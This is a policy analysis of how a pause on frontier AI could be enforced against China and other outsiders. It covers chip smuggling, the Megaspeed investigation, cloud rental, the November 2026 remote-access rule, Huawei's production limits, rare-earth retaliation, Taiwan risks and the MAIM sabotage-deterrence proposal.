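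The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists discover about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is well within Epoch's range, but both used CNAS's earlier work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

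A few large cases also make up most of the documented total. About half of it comes from one indictment, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Chinese trade statistics show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within about six months.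 The C4ADS records confirm that the routes exist, but they cover too little of the trade to show its size.

Restricting legal sales also encourages smuggling. While the United States blocked H20 sales between April and July 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch cites. A complete ban during a pause would give them an even stronger incentive.

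### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that allegedly helped China smuggle Nvidia chips, buys these chips and rents them out. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces it to an offshore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

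The 50,000 missing chips are a reason for suspicion, but the inventory gap does not show where they went, so Epoch's estimate of how many reached China runs from zero to 50,000. Megaspeed's Chinese customers are not evidence of smuggling either, since they could generally rent chips abroad legally. The largest customer is Alibaba, which also lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

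The US Commerce and Justice Departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement in November 2026. Commerce began it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents and the Singaporean authorities inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement mentions 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations but announces no charges against Megaspeed, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* points out.

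Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS has since reported that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to a New York Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

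The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that American agencies also disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four had favoured doing so and the Commerce Department had not. Two years after the investigation began, the government had neither charged the company nor blacklisted it. China might catch up with a halted American frontier in nine to 12 months, so an investigation this slow would come too late to protect a pause.

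### Tracking chips after the sale

The usual proposal for stopping smuggling is to make chips report their location, which the Chip Security Act could require. The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

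On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies, like Megaspeed, that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software verifies each chip's identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

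Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips so far, while Epoch estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million in 2026 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignore it. Inspection visits can also fail. Allen told Congress that smugglers have deceived inspectors about which servers they were looking at.

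Tracking can show that a chip has moved or stopped reporting, but it can't recover the chip. A smuggler can disconnect the chip and use it in China, where the police have no reason to seize it. The seller can then refuse that customer more chips, so tracking works better against a company that diverts repeated shipments than against a single large theft. Tracking also doesn't affect untracked chips already in China. Those chips may be harder to keep running because Nvidia would not service them, though ChinaTalk considers it unclear how much this matters.

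### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to import. Their engineers usually connect to the data centre over the internet, but in March 2025 some flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, built models there on Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). By early 2026 Chinese developers were also looking for ways to rent Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

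ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the least certain part of the total, because none of the four large American cloud companies would say how much they rent to Chinese customers. The estimate starts from known projects, such as a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds an upper limit of about 9 million, the number available to rent out of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025.

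The time signals take to travel between China and the data centres does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs. The chips have to exchange results quickly with one another, which they can do inside one Malaysian data centre as well as inside a Chinese one. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay, but a reader disputed this. A more practical limit is that the rented chips are spread across many sites and providers.

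### The November 2026 rule and its gaps

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies worldwide and also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries.

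National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

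The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers likely transit points for smuggling. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they report their shipments every month.

With 750 H100s, the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 53 years. A Chinese company could try to split its chips among data centres that each stay below the limit, but it would need more than 130 of them to assemble 100,000 chips, and the rule counts data centres that share work as one. However, 750 H100s could finish a run at MIRI's proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days, so a strict pause would need a much lower chip threshold.

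Disguised ownership is a more serious weakness. A Chinese company could rent chips through a front company, and the exporter might not know who the real customer was. The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. A company that runs such systems and trains AI models could be tempted to use exempt chips for both. The Commerce Department will judge licence applications case by case, so a government that wanted better relations with Beijing could approve many of them.

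The rule attaches conditions to chips because American export law deals mainly with goods, software and technology. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over chip rental itself. Nvidia says it supports such a law. Three Republican committee chairs have urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. The defence package does not include the bill, but it does include the AI Overwatch Act, which overlaps with it.

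Rented chips would be the easiest to take away under an enforced pause, because they are outside China and an American cloud company would have to obey an order to disconnect a customer. A host government might resist because it wants the investment. One Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 would supply a Chinese technology company with Nvidia's most advanced servers, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. But Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which would help with enforcement.

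### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will sell. Even Epoch's most favorable estimates for Huawei put the figure at only 6%. Nine smaller Chinese makers, including units of Alibaba and Baidu, have supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents in total, according to ChinaTalk.

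Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Half of Huawei's output in 2026 is the 950PR, a related chip that has slower memory and is designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips closely together, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72.

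Software is another handicap for Chinese chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI describes their programming tools as unstable and badly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend 950. Its yield, the share of processors that work, is not public, but Huawei's switch to smaller pieces of silicon, which are less likely to contain a defect, suggests that yield is a problem. Each Ascend 910C, the main model of 2025, contained two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. For the 950, Huawei reduced the size to about 400 square millimetres.

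Smaller pieces help because a single defect can ruin a piece, and a smaller piece is less likely to contain one. If defects are scattered at random, the share of pieces without any is e^(−DA), where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the piece's area in square centimetres. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces and 45% of the smaller ones would have no defects. Huawei also gets more pieces from each silicon wafer when they are smaller, but each piece holds fewer circuits.

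Low yields have probably not been the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month with its advanced methods in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thinks at most 20,000 of those wafers would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors a month. Huawei is also building its own factories.

### Memory and lithography

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, most of it from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The slower 950PR adds about 380,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of Huawei's output, more than 40%, depends on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

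Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supplied, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. Controls on memory therefore slow Chinese chip production more than limits on finished chips do. But they may not work for a whole decade. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* gives a more optimistic forecast for China, in which it catches up with the newest generation of memory in 2028.

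Lithography, the printing of circuits, limits the quality of Chinese chips. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older deep ultraviolet machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch thinks that Chinese-made advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same.

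The Match Act targets this part of the supply chain. Limits on new machines would stop Chinese factories from expanding, and limits on servicing could also reduce their current output, because lithography machines need specialist maintenance and spare parts. The effect of the servicing limits will depend on how often American officials refuse permission, since companies could still service machines with it. The act also needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or enough American pressure to substitute for it. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers, because factories that cannot buy foreign machines would have to buy Chinese ones.

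### Whether controls sped up China's chip industry

Huawei's growth is the main evidence that US chip controls helped China's own chip industry. Its revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum. That period began just before the United States banned the chips Nvidia had designed for China. With Nvidia largely excluded, Chinese companies that had preferred its chips had to buy Huawei's, and their orders helped pay for new factories and better software.

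The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would have supported its own industry anyway, through purchasing rules and restrictions on foreign chips. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Those restrictions are weaker evidence, since Beijing may have imposed them because Washington had just shown that it could cut off the supply.

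The two accounts can both be partly right. Limits on chip sales gave Huawei customers, while limits on machines and memory made it harder for Huawei to supply them. The second effect seems to have been larger so far, judging by Huawei's share of less than 4% and its dependence on foreign memory. IFP also expects that American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese ones. If so, selling China more chips to hold Huawei back would leave China with more computing power when a halt began.

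### Enough for a frontier run

The example run needs 100,000 H100s for 145 days. The table shows how many such runs each route could support at once if all its chips worked together.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Example runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2025 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) | About 5 |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 880,000 | About 9 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | About 10 |

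Smuggling and home production add to China's stock of chips each year. The rental figure is the number of chips available at one time, and companies lose access to them when a lease ends. Together, the three routes give China the use of about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in a year, not counting the chips it already had.

Far fewer than the 2.4 million are available for one training run. Many belong to competing companies, which also need them for experiments and serving customers, and half of Huawei's new chips are designed for inference. According to Epoch, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But if a developer could bring together a tenth of the 2.4 million, it could finish the example run in about two months.

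Perfect enforcement would not prevent this either. If governments stopped all smuggling and rental, and Huawei had only Chinese memory, Huawei would still make about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year at the 2026 rate. On paper, a fifth of those would be enough for the example run, though weaker software and memory would slow it down. China would also keep the chips already in its data centres.

Closing the routes would still slow China down. IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. If the leading American laboratories' advantage grew from about 16-fold to this range, China would take 10 to 12 months to catch up by Gan's formula, instead of about nine. The comparison is rough because IFP counts only one year's new chips, which would take years to outweigh the old ones.

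### Countries without a chip industry

A country that makes no AI chips has to import, smuggle or rent them, but isolation does not cut off supplies completely. Russia is on Washington's restricted list, yet smugglers still bring in American technology, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

Even small-scale smuggling could matter over several years. If a middle-sized state smuggled in a tenth of what China did in 2025, it would get about 48,000 H100-equivalents a year. It would need two years to collect enough for the example run with today's methods, or about ten months if the computing power needed kept falling by two-thirds a year. Methods would probably improve more slowly in an isolated state.

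China would have to help close these routes. Its dealers hold smuggled Nvidia chips that they could resell abroad, and Huawei could supply an outsider with new chips. The November rule applies only to companies from the listed countries, so most middle-sized states are also free to rent chips. The two powers would have to extend the rule before a halt, or an outsider could rent a large cluster while renting was still legal.

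A small host country might not need to smuggle or rent chips if it could seize a data centre on its territory. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites would be nearly enough for the example run even if each were only as fast as an H100, and many are probably faster. Location tracking would not reveal the seizure, because the chips would not have moved. The government would still need engineers who could train a frontier model and keep the machines running, and most of them work for the foreign companies whose chips it had seized.

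## Economic retaliation against chip controls

A middle-sized state that loses access to AI chips has little to withhold in return, and a small host country has even less. China can retaliate because factories worldwide depend on its minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

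Beijing also acts against foreign companies. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that had found TSMC-made parts in Huawei's AI chips, on its "unreliable entity" list, as Geopolitechs notes. In June 2026 it added ten American companies to its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*

China can also retaliate against American allies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents ran short of simple chips. In a deal with the United States, China then promised to let shipments resume, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). ASML is also based in the Netherlands,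 so any long embargo on China would need a Dutch government willing to risk such retaliation again.

### China's rare-earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong at high temperatures, which matters in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

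In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Many buyers waited weeks for an answer. By June the authorities had approved only about 25% of the applications from car suppliers, according to a European trade association cited by Autocar Professional.

Factories began to stop production within two months of China's curbs on rare earth exports. Suzuki halted production of most versions of its Swift from 26 May to 6 June. European suppliers closed several plants and production lines, as Fortune (2025) reported. Ford temporarily shut the factory that makes its Explorer, and its chief executive described the supply of rare earths as "hand-to-mouth" in Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’* (2025). A car needs only a small amount of these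 metals, but carmakers can't easily do without them. BMW has designed a main motor with no magnets but still needs rare earths for the small motors that move wipers and windows, according to Mining Weekly's *China's rare earth export curbs hit the auto industry worldwide*.

China restricted rare-earth exports in response to tariffs, but it also used the restrictions to get a chip control loosened. The United States retaliated in May by stopping American companies from selling chip design software to China, then lifted the ban in July as part of a deal to restart rare-earth shipments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the deal also included the renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

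### The October controls and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, goods made abroad.

China's rule on foreign goods resembles the American rules that cover chips made in Taiwan. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, and parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. A $10,000 component with $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium would meet the threshold. The usual American threshold for controlled parts is 25%.

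The notice also covers sputtering targets, pieces of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films onto silicon. The ministry would normally refuse exports for military use, and would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing could therefore have used the rule to slow the production of AI chips in Taiwan and South Korea.

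The part on foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and on 30 October he and President Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October controls and promised to end its investigations of American chip companies (Fortune, 2025). The United States suspended its new ownership rule and some measures against Chinese shipping (EY, 2025), and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. Beijing had forced Washington to postpone a new restriction, but the United States kept its main limits on advanced chips.

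The two governments describe the result differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. But Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing system of April 2025 is still in force, and Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that shipments remain far below their level before the trade war.

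| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths and related magnets, for all countries | In force |
| Controls of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

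Even where China has suspended the ban, it still has general licensing requirements and forbids exports of these materials to the American military, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### China's restraint in November 2026

The truce depended partly on a tacit bargain that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and Beijing would keep exporting minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The American rule of 16 November on rented chips put this bargain in doubt. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington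 persisted.

On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the December 2024 ban, three days before the suspension was due to expire. Beijing could have retaliated without an announcement by letting it lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further.

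The conflict over chip denial has therefore remained a trade dispute so far. But the November rule allows licences, nobody knows how strictly officials will enforce it, and Xi has his own reasons to want calm before a party congress in 2027. He also seems to trust his relationship with Trump, who leaves office in January 2029. An embargo meant to stop Chinese AI development would give Beijing much less reason to wait.

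### What a longer embargo would have to withstand

A mineral cutoff works faster than a chip cutoff. Factories hold small stocks of magnets, so losing the supply can stop production within weeks, whereas China keeps the chips it already has. If the United States halted its own AI developers and imposed a complete chip embargo on the same day, American and allied factories would probably close long before the embargo did much to Chinese AI. The US government would then face pressure to lift the embargo while its lead in AI was running out.

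Other supplies of rare earths will take time to develop. Andreas Kroll, who imports rare earths for German manufacturers, told Mining Weekly that the only solution for the next three years was an agreement with China. Even the American armed forces still need Chinese minerals. The Pentagon is supposed to stop buying them from January 2027 except in rare cases, but it has told contractors that it will grant exemptions where necessary, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by Interfax. The contractors had warned that without exemptions they could not supply missiles and engines needed for the conflict with Iran.

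China's leverage should weaken over a ten-year pause. Each cutoff encourages other countries to build mines and magnet factories, and governments could stockpile magnets before tightening chip controls. But chip controls would weaken too. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority is to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. It matters a great deal to an embargo which country ends its dependence on the other first, and neither is close to doing so.

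The United States might also endure more economic damage to enforce a pause than its concessions in 2025 suggest. It was then defending tariffs and a commercial lead, and neither justified closing car factories for long. A government that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept more damage. It would still have to persuade its voters, as well as allies such as Germany and Japan, whose factories would stop first.

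If the United States refused a pause and China joined one, China could use the same controls against American AI. A coalition that included China could withhold materials for chips, magnets and weapons, giving it considerably more leverage than the Netherlands and Taiwan have alone. The United States could respond with tariffs or financial sanctions, as it has before.

### Whether chip denial makes a war over Taiwan more likely

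China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that the island has a "silicon shield", meaning that China has a reason not to start a war because it would cut off chips that China and the rest of the world need. Export controls weaken this shield if China can no longer buy the chips.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that a war would cut off Chinese AI companies' chip supply if they depended on TSMC. If only American companies depended on it, China could hurt the United States by destroying TSMC's factories and would lose less itself. Thompson would therefore let China buy more chips and concentrate the controls on chipmaking machines.

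In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed research institute in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But captured factories would probably be useless. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that year that they could not operate after an invasion because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. A more plausible concern is that China might destroy the factories, or be less afraid of losing them.

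Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, takes the opposite view. He told a House committee in January 2026 that selling China Nvidia's H200 chips would speed up its military modernisation. If he is right, withholding chips would make an invasion of Taiwan harder to win and so less attractive. But this effect would take years, whereas China loses access to TSMC immediately.

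David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the former White House adviser) argued in 2023 that chips would matter little to Beijing's decision on whether to use force against Taiwan, which would depend mainly on the island's political future and on whether China expected to win. This seems right for the present controls, since Chinese customers still provided about a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2024. His argument would be less reassuring if China stayed out of MIRI's treaty, because the treaty's 28-nanometre rule would cut off most of the chips China still buys from Taiwan.

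Beijing could also demand concessions on Taiwan in exchange for a deal. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi told Trump that the relationship could suffer if the United States did not handle Taiwan properly. An American government that badly needed minerals, or China's signature on a pause, would find it harder to refuse.

### The comparison with the oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that chip controls could lead to war often cite Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, so Japan could no longer pay for American oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut off its supply too. Japan had enough oil for at most about two years, and less if it went to war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the East Indies. Graham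 Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, uses the case in *Destined for War* (2017) to show how economic pressure can push a country into a war it might well lose.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a total oil embargo on Japan. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued in the 1970s that he meant to let some oil through, and that officials under Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, turned the freeze on Japanese assets into a complete ban by never releasing money to pay for the oil. Waldo Heinrichs argued in *Threshold of War* (1988) that Roosevelt imposed the total embargo deliberately, to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If the first account is right, officials who grant or refuse chip licences could likewise make the controls much harsher than the president planned.

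Another dispute concerns how much the embargo mattered. Jeffrey Record, a military historian, argued in 2009 that it left Japan to choose between war and giving up its empire. But on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders had resolved to expand southward even if this meant war with Britain and the United States. This suggests that war was already likely, and that the embargo may have determined when it began.

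The comparison between chip controls and the 1941 oil embargo on Japan is weak in several respects. Oil is used up when it is burned, whereas chips keep working for years, and China makes a larger share of its own chips than Japan did of its own oil. Japan could hope to pump oil from wells it captured, but China could not expect to run TSMC's factories if it seized them. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons. Finally, the United States demanded that Japan withdraw its army from China, and chip controls have so far come with no comparable demand.

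An embargo to enforce a pause would be closer to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, because it would demand that China give up something Beijing considers vital. The risk of war would depend mostly on whether China's leaders think waiting will weaken their position. In 1941, Japan's navy was using up its oil while the American fleet grew. If the United States tightened chip controls and raced ahead in AI, China might also conclude that waiting would leave it weaker. If American developers had really stopped, China would be gaining on them and would have much less reason to risk a war.

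### The containment reading

Chip controls may also make China less willing to join a pause. In September the state-run Global Times asked Chinese experts about Amodei's call for a slowdown and the Trump administration's refusal to stop. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that they saw both as attempts to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them a decisive lead.

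These comments appeared in a state newspaper, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei's essay is a call for tighter chip controls on China as well as a slowdown. A Chinese official who argued for joining a pause would have to explain why the country proposing it was also trying to hold back China's AI industry.

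Supporters of controls can reply that scarcity gives Beijing a reason to bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says China should negotiate "night and day" to stop the spiral of new controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The truce fits this view, since China has traded minerals for American restraint on technology. Three days after the November rule, Beijing also promised closer cooperation on AI.

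But that promise was vague, and the bargains so far have concerned minerals, tariffs and the controls themselves. China has not offered to limit training in return for chips, and it restricted imports of the H20 even after the United States allowed sales again. Investors also expect controls to help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the November rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6%, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9%.

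The evidence so far suggests that China will make concessions to avoid new controls, but gives little reason to think it would halt its AI development in exchange. Washington has never offered that trade. It could name the controls it would lift in return for inspected limits on Chinese training, and stop its own developers first. Ma's objection would then be much harder to make, but the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether Beijing would agree.

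## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's AI programme

If trade pressure does not stop an outsider, the countries in a pause could threaten to damage its AI projects. The best-known plan for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival powers deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now works at Meta, proposed it in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*.

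*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM to deter countries from trying to reach superintelligence alone, not to enforce a pause. Countries could otherwise keep improving their AI, and the paper also wants the United States to stay competitive. But a pause needs some way to deal with countries that refuse to stop, and threatening sabotage might work against them too.

### The argument for MAIM

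*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics. It argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use the new weapons. They would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI, so in both cases they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

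In this account, the most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and build their own successors. Progress would then be so fast that a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in capability.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easy to damage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to hide underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt their chip supply for months or years.

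A state that felt threatened would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If the rival continued, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

Several measures are meant to keep this from getting out of hand:

- Governments tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay by MAIM's proponents, says the United States must make this clear to its rivals for deterrence to work.
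- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying data centres so heavily that a rival sees it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They let rivals check what the data centres are doing, at first by tolerating some espionage and later through chip tracking and inspections.

Under this plan, every government would deliberately leave its own AI industry open to attack.

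### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would disable a rival's AI project before the project had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such pre-emptive action to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

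The difference matters because a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project acts on a forecast. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US military, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He writes that peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

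In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks. A country under nuclear attack sees the missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be almost sure that its reply will be devastating. A country whose AI project is attacked can't count on any of these.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They add that it does not depend on attribution either, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who will carry it out. They hope MAIM will only have to last some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

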